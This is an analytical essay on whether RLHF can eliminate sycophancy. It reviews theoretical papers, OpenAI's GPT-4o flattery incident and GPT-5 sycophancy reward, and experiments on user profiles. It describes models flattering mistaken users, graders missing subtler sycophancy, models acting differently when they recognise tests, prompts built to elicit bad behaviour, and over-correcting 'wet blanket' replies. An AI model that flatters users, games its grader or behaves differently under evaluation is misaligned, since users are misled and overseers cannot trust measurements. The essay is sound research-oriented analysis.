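Sycophancy has risen during some experimental training runs and fallen during others. But several papers argue on theoretical grounds that human feedback can't remove it, or can't be relied on to remove it, however many comparisons a developer collects. This claim is stronger than the observation that any finite β leaves every answer at least a tiny probability. The papers' premises differ a lot, though, and some of the arguments concern problems other than sycophancy.

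### When two worlds produce the same labels

Suppose two possible worlds call for opposite answers, but raters would give the same labels in both. A method that uses only the labels can't do well in both worlds. Gaikwad (2025) tries to quantify the resulting loss in a working paper, *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*.

A fraction α of all prompts are "hard", meaning that raters have a systematic bias on them. In the first world, each label on a hard prompt favours the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε. In the second, the probability is ½ − ε, so raters are wrong more often than right. On every other prompt the labels are coin flips. The learner gets at most n labels and can choose which prompts to ask about as they come up. The quantity γ is the average value lost on hard prompts by following the policy that is best in the other world. Gaikwad concludes that in at least one of the worlds,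 any learner falls short of the best policy by at least

(γ/4)·exp(−n·α·κ(ε)), where κ(ε) = 4ε·artanh(2ε)

Here κ(ε) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε and one that does so with probability ½ − ε. It measures the information one hard label gives about which world is real. With α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the learner gets about 50 hard labels, each giving 0.081 nats, and the minimum loss is about 0.004γ. With n = 100 it is 0.17γ, and with n = 10,000 it is less than 10⁻¹⁸γ. Despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*, this formula taken at face value allows the gap to vanish as data accumulate.

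The formula understates the problem because its derivation assumes the learner has information it would not have. An example is the single prompt about the missing brother, with two possible answers and ε = 0.1.

| | The 24-hour rule is real | The 24-hour rule is a myth |
|---|---|---|
| Truly better answer | Agree | Correct |
| Chance that a rater favours the better answer | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that a rater favours agreement | 60% | 60% |

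The learner's data show which answer the rater chose but not whether it was the better one, which is the only difference between the two columns. Each label therefore carries zero nats of information about which world is real, instead of 0.081, so collecting more labels does not help.

If the two answers' rewards swap between the world where the rule is real and the world where it is a myth, a learner that corrects the user with probability q loses q·γ in the first world and (1 − q)·γ in the second. At least one of these losses is γ/2 or more. Gaikwad's inequality is still true, since γ/2 is larger than the stated minimum, but the exponential decay does not describe what more labels would achieve. The same holds for every hard prompt on which the better answer differs between the worlds, which is how the paper's hard prompts are constructed.

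Gaikwad also proposes a solution in which an oracle identifies the hard prompts and the learner takes a majority vote of the labels on them. For the values above, the paper's formula gives about 4,600 prompts, 230 of them hard, to reduce the expected loss to γ/100. This solution has the same flaw, because 60% of the votes would favour agreement in both worlds. The learner would also hardly need the oracle, because labels on all other prompts are split evenly at random, so any prompt with a consistent majority must be hard.

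A verified answer for each of those 230 labels would help. The developer could then count how often the raters were right and use a majority test to distinguish 60% from 40%, with an error rate of at most 1% by the paper's calculation. Gaikwad's practical suggestions partly provide these answers. They include checking the preference model against a held-out audit set and estimating the bias from adjudicated comparisons. Another suggestion, flagging prompts on which two preference models disagree, would miss a bias that all the raters share, because both models would learn the same 60%.

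The corrected argument is sound, but it proves only that some error cannot be removed, and that error need not be sycophancy. A model that always corrects the user is never sycophantic in either world, though it is wrong whenever the user is right. The argument also does not establish which world is real. In a world where most raters favour warranted corrections, a learner that relies on their ratings does well.

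Lovén and colleagues cite a related result from 2024. Lang and others proved that when raters see only part of what a policy does, training produces policies that make their performance look better than it is.

### When most raters share a bias

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, write the rating from each evaluator as

rating = true reward + that evaluator's bias + noise

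The identification problem is that raising the true reward of agreement by one point and lowering every evaluator's bias towards it by one point leaves all the ratings unchanged. If ratings favour agreement by 0.41 points, agreement may really be 0.41 points better, or it may be one point worse and raters overrate it by 1.41 points. Averaging over more ratings removes the noise but doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

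The paper's main negative result concerns a learner that becomes good at earning high ratings. If the answer with the best average rating is worse than the truly best answer by D points, then over T answers the learner loses at least

T·D − O(√(T·ln T))

The second term covers the period before the learner has learned what raters like. For 10,000 answers and D = 1, it is about 300 points, up to a constant factor, compared with a total of 10,000. A better learner loses more because it settles on the wrong answer sooner. This follows almost directly from the premise that the average rating favours the wrong answer. A positive tilt describes the same fault in the reward.

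Ghasemi and Crowley also examine whether consensus among raters can repair the ratings. The Dawid-Skene method, a standard technique from 1979, estimates each rater's reliability from how well that rater agrees with the others. In simulations it worked well when 20% of raters were biased but failed at 60%, because honest raters appear unreliable when they disagree with a biased majority.

Their own remedy is to occasionally check evaluators against facts or safety rules that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Each check multiplies an evaluator's weight by e^(−η·error), where η sets how quickly trust changes. Suppose eight of ten evaluators are biased, η is 0.5, and the biased evaluators' error averages one point more per check than the honest ones'. The biased group's combined weight starts at four times the honest pair's and falls below 1% of the honest pair's after 12 checks. If the learner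 checks one answer in ten, that takes about 120 answers.

This works only if evaluators who mislead on unchecked questions also do badly on the checked ones. In one simulation, an agent moves around a grid containing lava and a worthless "candy" square. The biased evaluators praise the candy and also understate the danger of the lava, and the agent checks their claims about the lava. If they had been truthful about the lava and wrong only about the candy, the checks would not have exposed them. Human raters may well be wrong only on the unchecked questions, since someone who marks questions about capital cities perfectly can still believe in the 24-hour rule.

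In another simulation, with a hopping robot, the listed settings use the true reward as the check, so the learner occasionally saw the right answer. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that when every evaluator is biased, recovery is impossible without external ground truth. Their theorem is therefore an argument against relying on ratings alone, and their algorithm shows that a little extra information can sometimes be enough.

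### Whether the form of the question is at fault

The broadest claim comes from *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without proofs or experiments. It argues that "no amount of preference data" can eliminate sycophancy, because the problem lies in asking people which answer is better. Their judgment combines accuracy, tone, detail and many other qualities whose importance depends on the situation, but a choice between two answers reduces all of this to one bit. Agreement with the user tends to correlate with quality, so a model learns agreement as a shortcut.

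A single comparison loses a great deal of information, but enough comparisons can measure how strongly raters prefer one answer to another to any desired precision. If raters reliably preferred a correction whenever one was due, enough varied comparisons could teach a capable reward model to prefer it too. The conclusion that human feedback can never remove sycophancy therefore needs the further premise that raters' preferences are biased or that the reward model can't represent them.

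Cheng proposes asking people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer they prefer. Cheng argues that factual errors and contradictions are discrete and checkable, so adding prohibitions steadily narrows the range of acceptable answers. But a rater who believes in the 24-hour rule would report the correction as the factual error. And with only two answers to choose from, rejecting one conveys the same information as preferring the other. The proposal is strong because it requires each error to be independently verifiable, and verification brings in information from outside the rater's preferences.

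Constitutional AI, Cheng's model for this approach, has an AI system critique and revise its answers according to written principles. Cheng cites Sharma and colleagues to support the claim that Claude, trained largely this way, is less sycophantic than its rivals. But the same researchers found that some kinds of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, so the principles evidently didn't eliminate it. Cheng accepts that prohibitions can't cover everything. Helpfulness, creativity and tone would still depend on preferences, and a model could obey a ban on endorsing falsehoods by never taking a position.

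### Learners that misread approval

Sycophancy might also persist when raters prefer honesty, if the model learns incorrectly what they approve of. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea using Berk-Nash rationalizability, a concept from economics that describes agents that act sensibly on a wrong picture of the world and then learn from the results of their own actions.

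Their learner either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them, and the rater approves or disapproves. It believes that a single number θ governs both cases: raters approve of agreement with probability θ and of correction with probability 1 − θ. It can't entertain the possibility that they approve of both. If it agrees a fraction s of the time, and the true approval rates are p_S for agreement and p_H for honest correction, its best estimate is

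θ = s·p_S + (1 − s)·(1 − p_H)

It then agrees if θ is above 0.5 and corrects if θ is below. The table shows where this leads.

| Approval of correction | Approval of agreement | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Always corrects |
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Always agrees |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Either, depending on the start |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Switches back and forth |

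Suppose raters approve of 80% of corrections and 60% of agreeing answers. A learner that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6, infers that only 40% of corrections would win approval, and never tries one. A learner that always corrects estimates θ at 0.2 and keeps correcting. A learner that starts out agreeing more than 75% of the time ends up agreeing, and below that rate it ends up correcting. Without the faulty assumption, it would always end up correcting, since Xu and colleagues show that this requires only that p_H be larger than p_S.

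Ordinary RLHF mostly avoids the trap that catches this learner. In a direct comparison between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, exactly one wins, so p_S and p_H add up to 1. The learner's assumption is then correct, and the strict condition p_H > 0.5 > p_S is equivalent to p_H > p_S. The argument applies better to ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up from a user. Even there, a policy that sometimes tries both answers would learn which one raters prefer, given a reward model that scores them separately.

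The researchers tested their predictions on six families of language models by showing each model its last ten choices and the feedback on them. They used a grid of 100 combinations of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 choices for each. Models rarely agreed when raters mostly approved of corrections and disapproved of agreement. When raters approved of both, outcomes varied widely between runs, and when they disapproved of both, models often switched between agreeing and correcting. These results fit the table, but they would also fit a much simpler rule of repeating whatever was just rewarded and switching after a failure. The experiments involved no training, so they can't show that sycophancy would survive changes to a model's weights.

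Xu and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to arrange the feedback so that raters approve of most corrections and disapprove of most sycophantic answers. In proposing this, they accept that good enough feedback does remove sycophancy, but they consider the remedy brittle because a new situation might change the approval rates. They prefer to change what the model is able to believe, for instance by changing its pretraining data or architecture, or by removing internal circuits. For sycophancy, the theory requires only that the model treat agreement and honesty as separate things. That would not help if raters really do approve of agreement more often, since a learner that understood its raters perfectly would then agree as well.

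### Two trilemmas that concern other problems

Lovén and colleagues' theorem is about overconfidence, although they call one of the outcomes in their trilemma the "autonomous sycophant". An agent reports how likely it is to succeed at a task, and a supervisor lets it proceed only if the report clears a threshold. The agent earns reward for accurate reports and for tasks it is allowed to carry out. They prove that if the agent's best option on some tasks has a chance of success below the threshold, no policy can always choose the best action, report its confidence accurately and act without being stopped.

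Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success but must report at least 90% to get permission to act. If its accuracy is scored by squared error, reporting 90% loses it only 0.04 points on average, so it will exaggerate whenever permission is worth more than that.

The mathematics does apply to a model that outputs the probability that a user's claim is true. Suppose the reward subtracts the squared error of that probability and adds 0.1 times the probability, because users like to hear that they are probably right. The reward is then highest when the probability is 5 percentage points too high, so a claim with a 10% chance of being true gets 15%. Any reward for pleasing the user distorts the probability, but the distortion shrinks in proportion to that reward and disappears without it. The distortion therefore comes from rewarding agreement and sets no lower limit on sycophancy.

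Lovén and colleagues' own solutions follow the same logic. In one, a separate critic reports confidence and earns nothing for getting tasks approved. In the other, an enforced rule makes the agent report truthfully and hand doubtful tasks to someone more competent. Both solutions remove a conflicting incentive. They don't need to supply missing information, because the setting already compares reports with what happened.

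A different trilemma appears in a position paper. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that RLHF can't represent the values of a diverse population, resist manipulation and changing conditions, and stay computationally affordable all at once. By their estimate, the computation needed for the first two grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which contexts vary. (Lovén and colleagues attribute this trilemma to Wolf and colleagues, whose theorem is about prompts.)

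Sahoo and colleagues list sycophancy among the symptoms, but none of the three properties concerns whether an answer is true. A model that represented everyone's preferences perfectly would still be sycophantic if most people liked being agreed with. A model also doesn't need to represent the whole world's values to tell one user that the police have no 24-hour rule. The suggested compromises, such as concentrating on about 30 core human-rights values or defending only against plausible threats, could all leave sycophancy unchanged.

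### Whether some prompt always brings the behaviour back

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if training leaves a behavior with even a small probability, some prompt can make that behavior almost certain.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

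P = w·P_bad + (1 − w)·P_good

The weight w can be tiny as long as it isn't zero. The second assumption is that the sources are distinguishable, so that each new sentence written by the bad source gives, on average, at least d nats of evidence that it is the one writing. The third is that the bad source scores below zero on a scale of behaviour from −1 to 1. If a user fills the prompt with n sentences typical of the bad source, the model treats them as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing, and

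odds of the bad source ≈ [w/(1 − w)]·e^(n·d)

This is Bayes's theorem again, with the prompt as the evidence. Suppose training at β = 0.1 has cut the weight of a sycophantic source from 30% to 0.002%. If each sentence of a prompt supplies one nat of evidence for that source, 11 sentences bring the odds back to about even, and 16 bring the weight above 99%. If training had made the weight a thousand times smaller, the prompt would need only seven more sentences to have the same effect.

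Wolf and colleagues extend the result to models with a protective instruction at the start of the prompt and to conversations in which each user turn is short. Both extensions also assume a limit on how much the evidence varies from one text to another. Best-of-N doesn't remove the problem either. If the bad source has 99% of the weight and always agrees with the user, all 16 samples in best-of-16 will be sycophantic 85% of the time. In experiments with LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues built prompts in this way that produced the unwanted behaviour. They also found preliminary signs that RLHF makes bad behaviour easier to distinguish, which would shorten the prompt needed to produce it.

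The proof doesn't depend on human feedback. It applies equally to a model trained entirely on verified facts, if some sycophantic source keeps a non-zero weight, so better information wouldn't change the result. A perfect filter on the model's output would change it, because the replies would then no longer come from the mixture.

The theorem also has little bearing on how often ordinary users meet sycophancy, because it shows only that some prompt can elicit it. That prompt might be a transcript in which an assistant endorses one false claim after another. Someone who writes 16 sentences of this kind is probably trying to make the model agree. The worried sibling writes one or two sentences about the police, and nothing in the proof implies that these favour the sycophantic source. Long conversations are a more realistic concern, because once a model has given way several times, its own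 replies become evidence that the assistant in this conversation gives way.

The mixture assumption is also an idealisation. Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two parts, but the proof needs parts that stay distinguishable however long the text becomes. If a model agreed with users through scattered mistakes rather than a consistent sycophantic character, a few examples in the prompt might reveal little about what it would do next.

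### What other information changes

Developers usually have evidence other than biased ratings about which answer is better, and a moderate amount of it can outweigh the bias. The arguments about labels assume they have none. If 60% of raters choose agreement when the user is wrong, training at β = 0.1 would raise a policy's agreement rate from 30% to 96%. If the developer replaces a quarter of those labels with verified ones, which always favour correction, agreement wins only 45% of the comparisons, and the same training lowers the rate from 30% to 5.4%. Replacing one label in six would leave the rate at 30%.

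This calculation assumes that the reward model treats verified and unverified topics alike. If it can tell them apart, it may learn to reward correcting the user on questions with an answer key and agreeing with the user on all others. Verified answers would then remove sycophancy only on the topics they cover.

A written principle can instruct the model not to endorse claims that it has good reason to think false. This uses the model's own knowledge as evidence, even when the raters lack that knowledge. A bias detector can do something similar if it can also detect when the user is wrong.

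For sycophancy in particular, a developer can sometimes train against it without knowing which answer is true. The developer can ask the model about missing-person reports with no opinion attached, then ask again as a user who asserts the 24-hour rule. If the answer changes, the model has deferred to a bare assertion. Training it to give the same answer both times would remove that deference in either of the two worlds in the table. If the model's neutral answer is wrong, this training won't correct it, but the error won't be sycophantic. The hard part is deciding when a user has offered evidence that should change the answer.

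Measuring sycophancy requires much the same information as reducing it. A researcher who reports that a model endorsed 200 false claims must know that the claims were false, and could use similar claims for training. The non-identifiability argument is strongest where nobody has an answer key and the model has no firm view of its own. For example, a user who asks whether their business plan is sound may get praise that raters like, and the raters and the developer may both be unable to tell whether the plan deserved it.

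## How far training aimed at sycophancy has reduced it

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It withdrew the update within days. Later that year, OpenAI included a measure of sycophancy in the reward when training GPT-5, and reported that sycophancy fell by about 70% in live conversations. Few other developers have said as much about how a change in the reward affected sycophancy in a widely used chatbot.

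### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains each update of its chat models with reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

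Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The odds rule shows how this could happen, because rewards add up but the agreement rate doesn't rise in equal steps. If the reference policy agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, β = 0.1 and the combined reward favours correction by 0.2 points, training lowers agreement to 5.5%. Three changes that each shift the reward by 0.1 points towards agreement would then raise the rate to 13.6% after the first, 30% after the second and 54% after the third. These numbers are only illustrative, because OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

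Adding the thumbs data was risky because the user rating the answer is the one who holds the mistaken belief. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, but defends it as useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The tests before release had much the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. An answer that pleased a mistaken user would have counted as a success both in training and in this test. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those required before deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

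OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an earlier model is a reliable fix, but it also discards any improvements the update made.

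OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and said the company would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would help less with mistakes they never discover. For example, if the worried sibling waits 24 hours and the brother then walks in, the sibling has no reason to think worse of the chatbot. OpenAI later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user metrics look good, which addresses such mistakes more directly.

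### A sycophancy score in the reward

In training GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy on conversations representative of real use and used the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It then evaluated the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad response. On this test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040.

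OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of real responses from early tests with users. It was 69% less common in the fast version of GPT-5 than in GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less among paying users. OpenAI used the most recent GPT-4o for this comparison, months after withdrawing the unusually sycophantic April update, so that update doesn't explain the size of the drop.

GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the new reward. But the new reward could plausibly have caused a fall of this size. For a fairly rare behaviour, a drop of 69–75% lowers the log-odds by about 1.2 to 1.4. At β = 0.1, an average reward difference of 0.12 to 0.14 points would produce that change.

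A KL penalty probably doesn't explain why a quarter to a third of the sycophancy remained. If GPT-4o had been sycophantic in 10% of its responses, reducing that to 3.1% would require only 0.035 nats of divergence, and removing it entirely would require 0.105. Any reward that clearly favoured correction could outweigh the penalty for so small a divergence. The remaining sycophancy more likely came from other rewards that still favoured agreement, from conversations unlike those in training, or from training that stopped before reaching the optimum.

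The grader may also have missed some sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say whether it evaluated GPT-5 with a different grader from the one that supplied the reward. This matters because a policy can learn to be sycophantic in ways that its grader misses. For example, suppose 10% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the grader detects nine tenths of them. If training removes 90% of the detected answers and none of the others, 1.9% of the model's answers will still be sycophantic, but the same grader will detect only 0.9%.

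| What happens to the answers the grader misses | Fall the grader reports | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| They stay at 1% of all answers | 90% | 81% |
| They rise to 3% of all answers | 90% | 61% |

In the second case, the model has partly replaced obvious sycophancy with a subtler kind, but the grader's figures are the same as in the first. A developer could detect this by having people who know the right answers check a random sample of the model's answers, including ones the grader passed.

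### Other remedies

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on generated examples in which a user's opinion had no connection to whether a claim was true, so copying the opinion didn't help predict the right answer. This reduced the models' agreement with users on prompts that weren't in the training data. The resulting models can also serve as less sycophantic reference policies for later RLHF.

Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to recognise sycophancy, and lowered the reward of answers that triggered it. This reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling, but that is a weak test of the probe. Best-of-16 can multiply the probability of any answer by at most 16, including sycophantic answers that the probe misses. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty could multiply the probability of such answers by thousands,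 so the same probe might fail there.

Consistency training, in which a model learns to give the same answer with and without the user's opinion, changes the data in a way that also supplies a new reference. On average, it minimises

KL(π₀(·|neutral question) ‖ π(·|question with opinion))

where π₀ is the model before the training. If the model endorses an error 2% of the time when nobody has suggested it and 30% of the time when the user believes it, this divergence is 0.28 nats. The usual KL penalty would be zero, because it compares the policy with the reference on the same prompt, where both agree 30% of the time. Consistency training therefore measures the change that the user's opinion causes, which the usual penalty ignores. A model that had trained only on bare opinions might learn to ignore good evidence too, so the data would also need examples in which the model does update its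 answer.

The experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues with AI judges is also a controlled test of changing the reward, because half of its rubrics discouraged agreement. For example, the opposite of the courtesy rubric rewarded "blunt honesty", and the opposite of the social harmony rubric rewarded factual corrections even when they created friction. These rubrics lowered inappropriate agreement by only one percentage point compared with a neutral judge. Nineteen of the 20 models fell below the neutral model's rate, so the direction was consistent, but the effect was tiny for a reward that explicitly favoured correction.

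GRPO's sampling may partly explain the result. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the judge gave each a whole-number score from 1 to 5. When all eight receive the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. If the model challenges a particular claim only 5% of the time, about 66% of its groups of eight contain no challenge to reinforce, and at 1% about 92% contain none. Each step covered only 16 prompts, and many of those came from users who weren't mistaken. A fairer test of this remedy would run longer, use prompts chosen for their false claims, and start from a model that already corrected users fairly often.

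A rubric's wording can affect sycophancy even if nobody intends it to. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values at random, emphasising data responsibility, realistic expectations, clinical precision or intellectual objectivity produced less inappropriate agreement than emphasising their opposites. The rubric for data responsibility penalised answers that "validate false information to please the user", which is close to a definition of sycophancy. The rubric for the opposite of realistic expectations rewarded optimism and penalised answers that dwelt on obstacles.

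All of these remedies change the data, the reward or the reference model. None of them adjusts the strength of the KL penalty, and adjusting it can't reverse the sign of a reward difference.

### Measurements of models from 2026

Developers' recent reports give less detail about sycophancy than OpenAI gave for GPT-5. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 still followed most of the users' suggestions on the test by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad. The two results are compatible because a model can improve a lot on its predecessor in one kind of conversation and remain easy to sway in another.

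OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the default ChatGPT models introduced in August, lists no evaluation of sycophancy in its contents. The nearest measure is of emotional reliance. Simulated users hold long, deliberately difficult conversations with the model, and the score is the share of its messages that comply with OpenAI's policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961, and the model it replaced scored 0.989. OpenAI considered the two largely comparable and saw no increase in undesirable responses in tests with real users. A model could discourage emotional reliance and still endorse the 24-hour rule, so this score doesn't show whether the gains OpenAI reported for GPT-5 have lasted.

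Models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes all such scores harder to trust. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs in the model's internal activations that it regarded the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

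The 43% figure covers audits in general, not just those for sycophancy. But if a model recognised 43% of tests, and was sycophantic 2% of the time when it thought it was being tested and 10% of the time otherwise, an audit would find a rate of 6.6% while real users experienced 10%. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Random samples of real conversations, like the one OpenAI took for GPT-5, mostly avoid the problem.

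### What happens when the model knows the user

Many assistants now store a profile of the user and place it before each new message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects sycophancy in 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. They used 3,298 messages, each of which invited agreement with one of 953 fictional people. Every model answered the same messages with no added context and in 12 conditions that added a profile, a long earlier conversation, or both. A language model judged whether each answer failed to challenge a claim that needed correction.

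With no added context, the 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% (about six of the 3,298 answers) to 47.88%. The grader matched human judgements on 92–93% of the examples the researchers checked, so differences between very low rates mean little, but grading errors can't plausibly explain a range this wide. All 14 are finished models that their developers had trained as assistants, so assistant training can evidently lead to very different rates on the same test.

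The table gives the average change in inappropriate agreement when the researchers added context. Each long conversation contained about 32,000 tokens.

| Added context | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| The profile of a very different person | +0.35 |
| A long series of maths, science and coding questions | −1.45 |
| A long conversation with the same user | +1.70 |
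| A long conversation with a very different person | +2.2 |
| The user's profile and the maths, science and coding questions | +2.42 |
| The user's profile and a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |

Without context, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average, and a single paragraph about the user increased that rate by roughly a third. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A mismatched profile had no clear effect, so the models were responding to the profile's content, not merely to its presence.

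Earlier conversations seem to work differently, perhaps because personal conversation puts a model in a more accommodating mode that carries over to the next message. A conversation with somebody else raised agreement slightly more than one with the same user, so the models can't simply have been learning what this user wanted to hear. Agreement rose by 2.4 points even when only about 10% of the earlier text was personal conversation and the rest was technical questions.

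Part of the profile effect might be reasonable. The researchers wrote each message to suit a particular person, so the profile could make that person's claim more believable. If someone says that a procedure is standard in their hospital, learning that they are a nurse is evidence for the claim. The grader's fixed labels for each claim wouldn't reflect this. Separating the two effects would require some profiles that reveal only a user's opinions and others that reveal only their expertise.

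Models were also more sycophantic towards people who seemed not to want disagreement. With no added context, they agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user sounded closed to other views and 14.0% of the time when the user invited them. On average, a profile had almost the same effect on high-stakes messages (6.99 points) as on medium-stakes ones (6.94 points).

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Meta's results provide such evidence, at least for invented profiles placed just before a message. Real memories are often sparse or out of date, so their effect may be smaller.

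Training on prompts without profiles might not remove this kind of sycophancy. A KL penalty wouldn't necessarily restrain it either, since the reference policy may respond to a profile in the same way. Consistency training could address it directly by pairing versions of each question with and without the profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest the simpler measure of summarising the profile differently or leaving it out when the user needs a factual correction. This requires no further training, but the assistant must first recognise that the user may be wrong.

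### Correcting people who are right

Training against sycophancy can make a model too ready to disagree. Sycophancy fell in Claude Sonnet 5, but Anthropic also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its term for responses that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The two changes may have separate causes, but we would expect both if training had partly taught the model to be less agreeable in general.

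A general shift of this kind can do more harm than the sycophancy it removes. For example, if 80% of users are right, a model that agrees with 90% of them and with 30% of mistaken users gives the wrong verdict 14% of the time. Training that lowers the log-odds of agreement by 2 in every conversation reduces agreement with mistaken users to 5.5%. But it also reduces agreement with users who are right to 55%, so the model now gives the wrong verdict 37% of the time.

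A test that contains only mistaken users can't detect whether a model also contradicts users who are right. The messages that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used include no claims labelled as valid, and their main measure doesn't count an unjustified challenge as an error, so a model that disputed everything would score a perfect 0%. The results don't rule out that the models with the lowest rates are argumentative, though they don't show that they are. Developers need to report how often a model contradicts users who are right alongside how often it agrees with those who are wrong.

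Some evidence suggests that over-correction is avoidable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer "unnecessarily judgmental caveats". Refusal is a different problem from sycophancy, but both require a model to distinguish between two kinds of request that call for opposite responses.

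Warmth is harder to separate from agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Nature*, 2026, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues) found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. The supportiveness rubric from Meta's experiment suggests one reason. It rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views and penalised those that challenged the user, so a judge following it would penalise a kind correction.

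Of the 20 models trained on warm values, only the one trained to value mentorship didn't agree inappropriately more often than the neutral model. Training against empathy was the only opposite rubric that didn't reduce inappropriate agreement. These differences are small enough to be chance. Still, a rubric could reward a sympathetic tone and an accurate correction separately, so that a model wouldn't earn more reward by dropping the correction to sound kinder.

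### Sycophancy that the training doesn't target

Reducing false agreement may not reduce flattery or sycophancy in personal advice, because different forms of sycophancy can vary independently. During DPO, for example, OLMo 3 became less likely to accept users' framing but more likely to reassure them.

Forms of sycophancy that training does not target can matter as much as factual errors. Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic AI decreases people's prosocial intentions and promotes dependence on it. These effects could arise from an answer that contains no false statement, such as one that takes the user's side in a family quarrel, and a reward for correcting factual claims would not penalise that answer.

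When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated emotional dependency as a separate problem from sycophancy. It said it was still researching how to measure dependency, partly because the problem seemed to be rare. Even a large reduction in something rare is hard to verify. If one response in 1,000 encourages dependency, a random sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no examples.
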